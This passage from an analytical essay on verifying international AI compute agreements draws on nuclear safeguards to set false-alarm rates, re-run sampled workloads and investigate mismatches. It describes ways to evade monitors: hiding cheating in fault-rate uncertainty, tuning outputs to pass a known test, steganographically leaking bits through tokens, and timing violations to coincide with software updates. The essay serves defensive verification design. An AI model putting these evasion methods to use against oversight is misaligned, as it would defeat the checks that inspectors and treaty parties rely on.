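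The inspectorate can also do fewer checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that a group of chips with slow enough links to the outside cannot take part in a large training run, whatever the chips are computing. Inspectors who have confirmed that the links are slow enough don't need to classify every job on those chips.

### A mismatch without a cause

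The problem of honest mismatches between rival states is a main concern of Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety group. He expects a monitoring system to screen millions of workloads a day, even if it checks only a sparse random sample. It would work as follows:

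1. Devices on the servers' network cables compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator keeps the traffic itself.
2. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers on its own site.
3. Each side re-runs the work there on a computer that it trusts, and the two computers must agree before any result leaves.

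If the operator cannot supply data that match a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the re-run gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the workload or something may have broken. If the two computers disagree, the only information that leaves is the fact that they disagree, which starts an investigation.

Cankaya writes that a mismatch "does not come with a label" showing whether a cheat, a cosmic ray or an error by the checking software caused it. He expects false positives to make the agreement collapse quickly if the verifier treats every bug as a violation. But the checks deter less if both sides know they can explain away any mismatch as a malfunction.

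The second danger weakens the main argument for sampling, which assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they check it. A government that wants to cheat secretly has to escape every check, so inspectors only have to catch it once. If they check one workload in 100 and the government runs 500 forbidden ones, they have a 99.3% chance of checking at least one of them. But a single real mismatch would not stand out among 100 honest ones a day.

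The inspectors could instead watch the total number of flags. Suppose honest work produces 100 flags a day and a state's cheating adds ten. If the inspectors check one workload in 100, those ten flags correspond to about 1,000 forbidden workloads a day. Over a year, honest work would produce 36,500 flags, with a random standard deviation of 191, so the extra 3,650 would be obvious if the inspectors knew the honest rate exactly. If their estimate of that rate has a standard deviation of 10%, the extra flags amount to one standard deviation, and a test with α at 5% catches them 26% of the time. A state could hide cheating in the uncertainty about the fault rate, as it could hide a removal of material in the uncertainty in MUF.

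Cankaya therefore wants tests to show which false positives are typical and where they come from. He also wants the two sides to agree beforehand on a procedure that discloses more at each step and ends by attributing the mismatch to either error or malice. He does not write this procedure, and he treats the investigation as a partly political question outside the draft's scope. He asks readers what they could borrow from nuclear, chemical and biological verification.

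He also calls for an agreed rate of faults, above which they would raise suspicion, but his reason differs from a nuclear inspector's. The verifier's computer has access to the operator's secrets, and it can pass one bit of information to the verifier by deliberately producing a wrong result that blocks a disclosure. At 100 faults a day, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about three days. The limit in his draft thus protects the operator from the verifier. A limit on honest mismatches would protect both, and the same measurements could be used to set it.

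A cleaner solution is to remove the noise. Cankaya cites a system called Verde, which fixes the order of additions and gets bit-for-bit identical results on several types of Nvidia chip. A compute monitor would then be more like a store of sealed fuel assemblies, where any difference needs an explanation, than a plutonium powder plant. Bit flips and bugs would still occur, but they should be much rarer than rounding differences. Karvonen and colleagues accept that exact matching works when the model, software and chip are all fixed, but they expect statistical tests to remain necessary because operators use many kinds of chip and software. A treaty could require fixed software for the monitored work, though operators would probably resist if it slowed their chips.

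### Name the amount to be detected

Five practices from nuclear safeguards would help set false-alarm rates for compute monitors, though each faces an objection. One is to state how large a violation the system must detect.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues' method, tested on Qwen3-30B-A3B, missed an attacker who hid 0.03 bits in each token. At that rate, copying the model's 30 billion parameters at 16 bits each would take about 16 trillion tokens, so the attack is useless for stealing the model. But leaking a 256-bit key would take about 8,400 tokens, or 30 answers of average length.

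Some rules, however, have no natural amount of evasion to detect. A limit on training can specify a number of operations, even if better algorithms make that limit less effective. But a single answer can break a ban on, for example, using a model to design a pathogen, and no sampling scheme will catch that reliably. Cankaya asks his readers what scale of evasion would matter, and that question needs an answer before anyone can choose a threshold.

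### Fix both error rates in advance

Once the amount is fixed, the parties can set α and β before they see any data. Otherwise each side will want to move the threshold after a result it dislikes. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false positives than a cloud provider that wants to avoid disturbing its customers. Their classifier outputs a probability, so the regulator and the provider could each choose a threshold without retraining the model.

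An adversary who knows the test can tune its work to pass. Karvonen and colleagues demonstrated this on a simple test that measures how surprising the tokens are on average. An operator running a coarsely rounded model changed the randomness setting until its average matched that of an honest operator, and the test then did little better than chance. The test that used the seed still detected the rounding, because the seed leaves the operator almost no freedom in choosing tokens.

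In nuclear accountancy, inspectors can publish the test because they can calculate the diverter's best strategy and base β on it. Nobody can do this for software yet. The best available β comes from the disguise that has been hardest to detect so far, such as the one behind the 43% in Rahman and Tajdari's tests. The 92% average would be the right figure only if evaders picked disguises at random. Any published β should also have an expiry date, because evaders will keep looking for better disguises. The choice of workloads to re-run has to stay secret, like the inspectors' choice of cans to open.

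### Share the false-alarm probability

An inspectorate must divide its total false-alarm probability among sites, tests and days, as it would for repeated material balances. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues propose a method that also covers an unlimited period. A simplified version with one type of event works as follows.

Suppose that at most 5% of honest answers contain a suspicious mismatch, meaning that the operator's token differed from the expected one and the two were not nearly tied. The monitor starts a tally at 1 and multiplies it by 2.9 after each answer with a suspicious mismatch and by 0.9 after each answer without one. For honest work the average factor is at most 0.05 × 2.9 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 1, so the tally does not grow on average. Similarly, a gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 dollars. If the alarm sounds at 200,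 the chance of a false alarm is at most 0.5%, however long the monitoring lasts. If an attack raises the share of suspicious answers to 30%, the tally reaches 200 after about 22 answers.

The real method averages seven such tallies, for mismatches of different sizes, and adjusts the factors as it goes. Another 0.5% covers the risk that the estimate of the honest rate is too low. In tests on four models, the method raised no false alarms. The 1,000 test streams were resampled from recorded answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials would be. The method caught every stream from an attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Against an attacker who knew the seed and changed only nearly tied tokens, the share it caught ranged from all streams on some models to none on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

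The 1% guarantee applies to each monitor and each calibration. Ten thousand servers with one monitor each would produce at most about 100 false alarms in total, not per day. But the guarantee no longer holds when the software or the mix of requests changes. If the operator recalibrates every month, each server has a new 1% chance of a false alarm each time, and the limit rises to about 1,200 a year. Reducing that to one a year would require raising the alarm level from 200 to about 240,000. Because the tally grows by multiplication, an attack would need only a little more than twice as many answers to reach the higher level.

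Real errors do not follow a bell curve. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens got the worst possible score. The tally avoids this problem by counting events instead of assuming a shape for the errors, but it does not handle shared software faults. A bug that spreads to all 10,000 servers in one update can set off all their alarms within hours, and no way of dividing α accounts for that. Inspectors would have to count alarms with a common cause as one incident, but a patient cheat might try to time violations to coincide with updates.

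### Estimate errors from paired runs

For compute, the equivalent of the IAEA's paired measurements is to run the same workload on the operator's system and on a trusted one. Both systems have to run the model at the same numerical precision. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* reports that Karvonen and colleagues' test wrongly flagged honest 4-bit versions of three models when the trusted copy ran at full precision. When the trusted copy was also 4-bit, the test produced no false positives and still caught every altered model that the researchers tried.

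An inspectorate could collect more of these comparisons in an afternoon than the IAEA has collected for plutonium in decades. A larger sample would allow less cautious estimates of honest rates. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated these rates from 125 answers per model, and their formula treats an event that never occurred in those answers as one that could occur 5.6% of the time. With 10,000 answers, the figure would be 0.07%.

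The objection is that compute has no long error record. Weighing methods stay much the same for decades, but compute operators replace chips every few years and update software often, and each change can make the old pairs useless. A large sample from one week is also unlikely to include faults that occur only twice a year.

Operators may also benefit from noise. If mixed hardware widens the normal range for honest runs, an operator who wants to hide something has a reason to keep its hardware mixed, just as the operator of a plutonium plant might prefer poor scales. In nuclear safeguards, the IAEA addresses this with a list of target values for measurement uncertainty. A similar list for each chip and software version would let inspectors reject a noisy setup, but someone would have to update it several times a year.

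### Open an inquiry before any penalty

A compute agreement needs a series of steps for investigating flags, like the IAEA's, because most flags will have innocent causes. The steps could be to repeat the computation on another machine, look for the same mismatch at other sites that use the same software, request the operator's maintenance records, and then carry out an inspection. Daley adds that the parties should agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and how to respond to one. He suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the suspension of market access.

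One objection is that the process may be too slow, because a training run may finish in days. Each step would therefore need a deadline, perhaps hours for the re-run and a day or two for the records.

Every step also reveals more about the operator's work. A verifier that wanted to spy could try to provoke mismatches to look inside, which is another reason to limit faults on the verifier's side too.

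Cankaya's rule that missing data count as failure also needs softening, because a broken disk would have the same result as deliberately deleting evidence. The parties could require the operator to keep two copies and agree on how many losses a year are excusable. That number has to be small, because a cheating operator would use all of it to delete evidence.

### What a pilot would have to measure

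No agreement could set these numbers today, because the published tests use a few open models, a few chips and mostly simulated cheating. A pilot on real traffic would have to measure:

- how often honest re-runs mismatch, for each combination of chip, software version and type of work
- what share of the mismatches recur on an independent machine
- how strongly they cluster, for example after software updates
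- how often a team that knows the threshold gets a stated amount of forbidden work past the checks
- how long it takes to resolve a flag, and what the operator has to disclose in the process

The pilot could measure the rate of random mismatches quickly. At a rate of 0.01% and a million checks a day, four days would give about 400 flags, enough to estimate the rate to within 10%. Shared faults would take much longer, because the precision depends on the number of separate incidents rather than the number of checks. Estimating their rate to within 20% would take about 100 incidents. If each site has five a year, the pilot would need to run at 20 sites for a year.

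An AI company could start measuring false-alarm rates without waiting for a treaty. Rinberg and colleagues note that the system that catches theft also catches bugs, so a company has its own reasons to re-run a sample of its traffic. Its records would show whether the false-alarm rate is nearer one in a hundred or one in a million, although they would not persuade a rival government.

To produce evidence that both sides accept, Daley recommends joint testing, with independent replication and published confidence intervals, before governments commit to treaty positions. He cites as a precedent the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with parallel national or unofficial exercises. Some of the testing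 should be blind, meaning that the team that plants violations tells the inspectors nothing. The inspectors then have to distinguish real mismatches from bugs, and the testers can count how often the inspectors blame the wrong cause.
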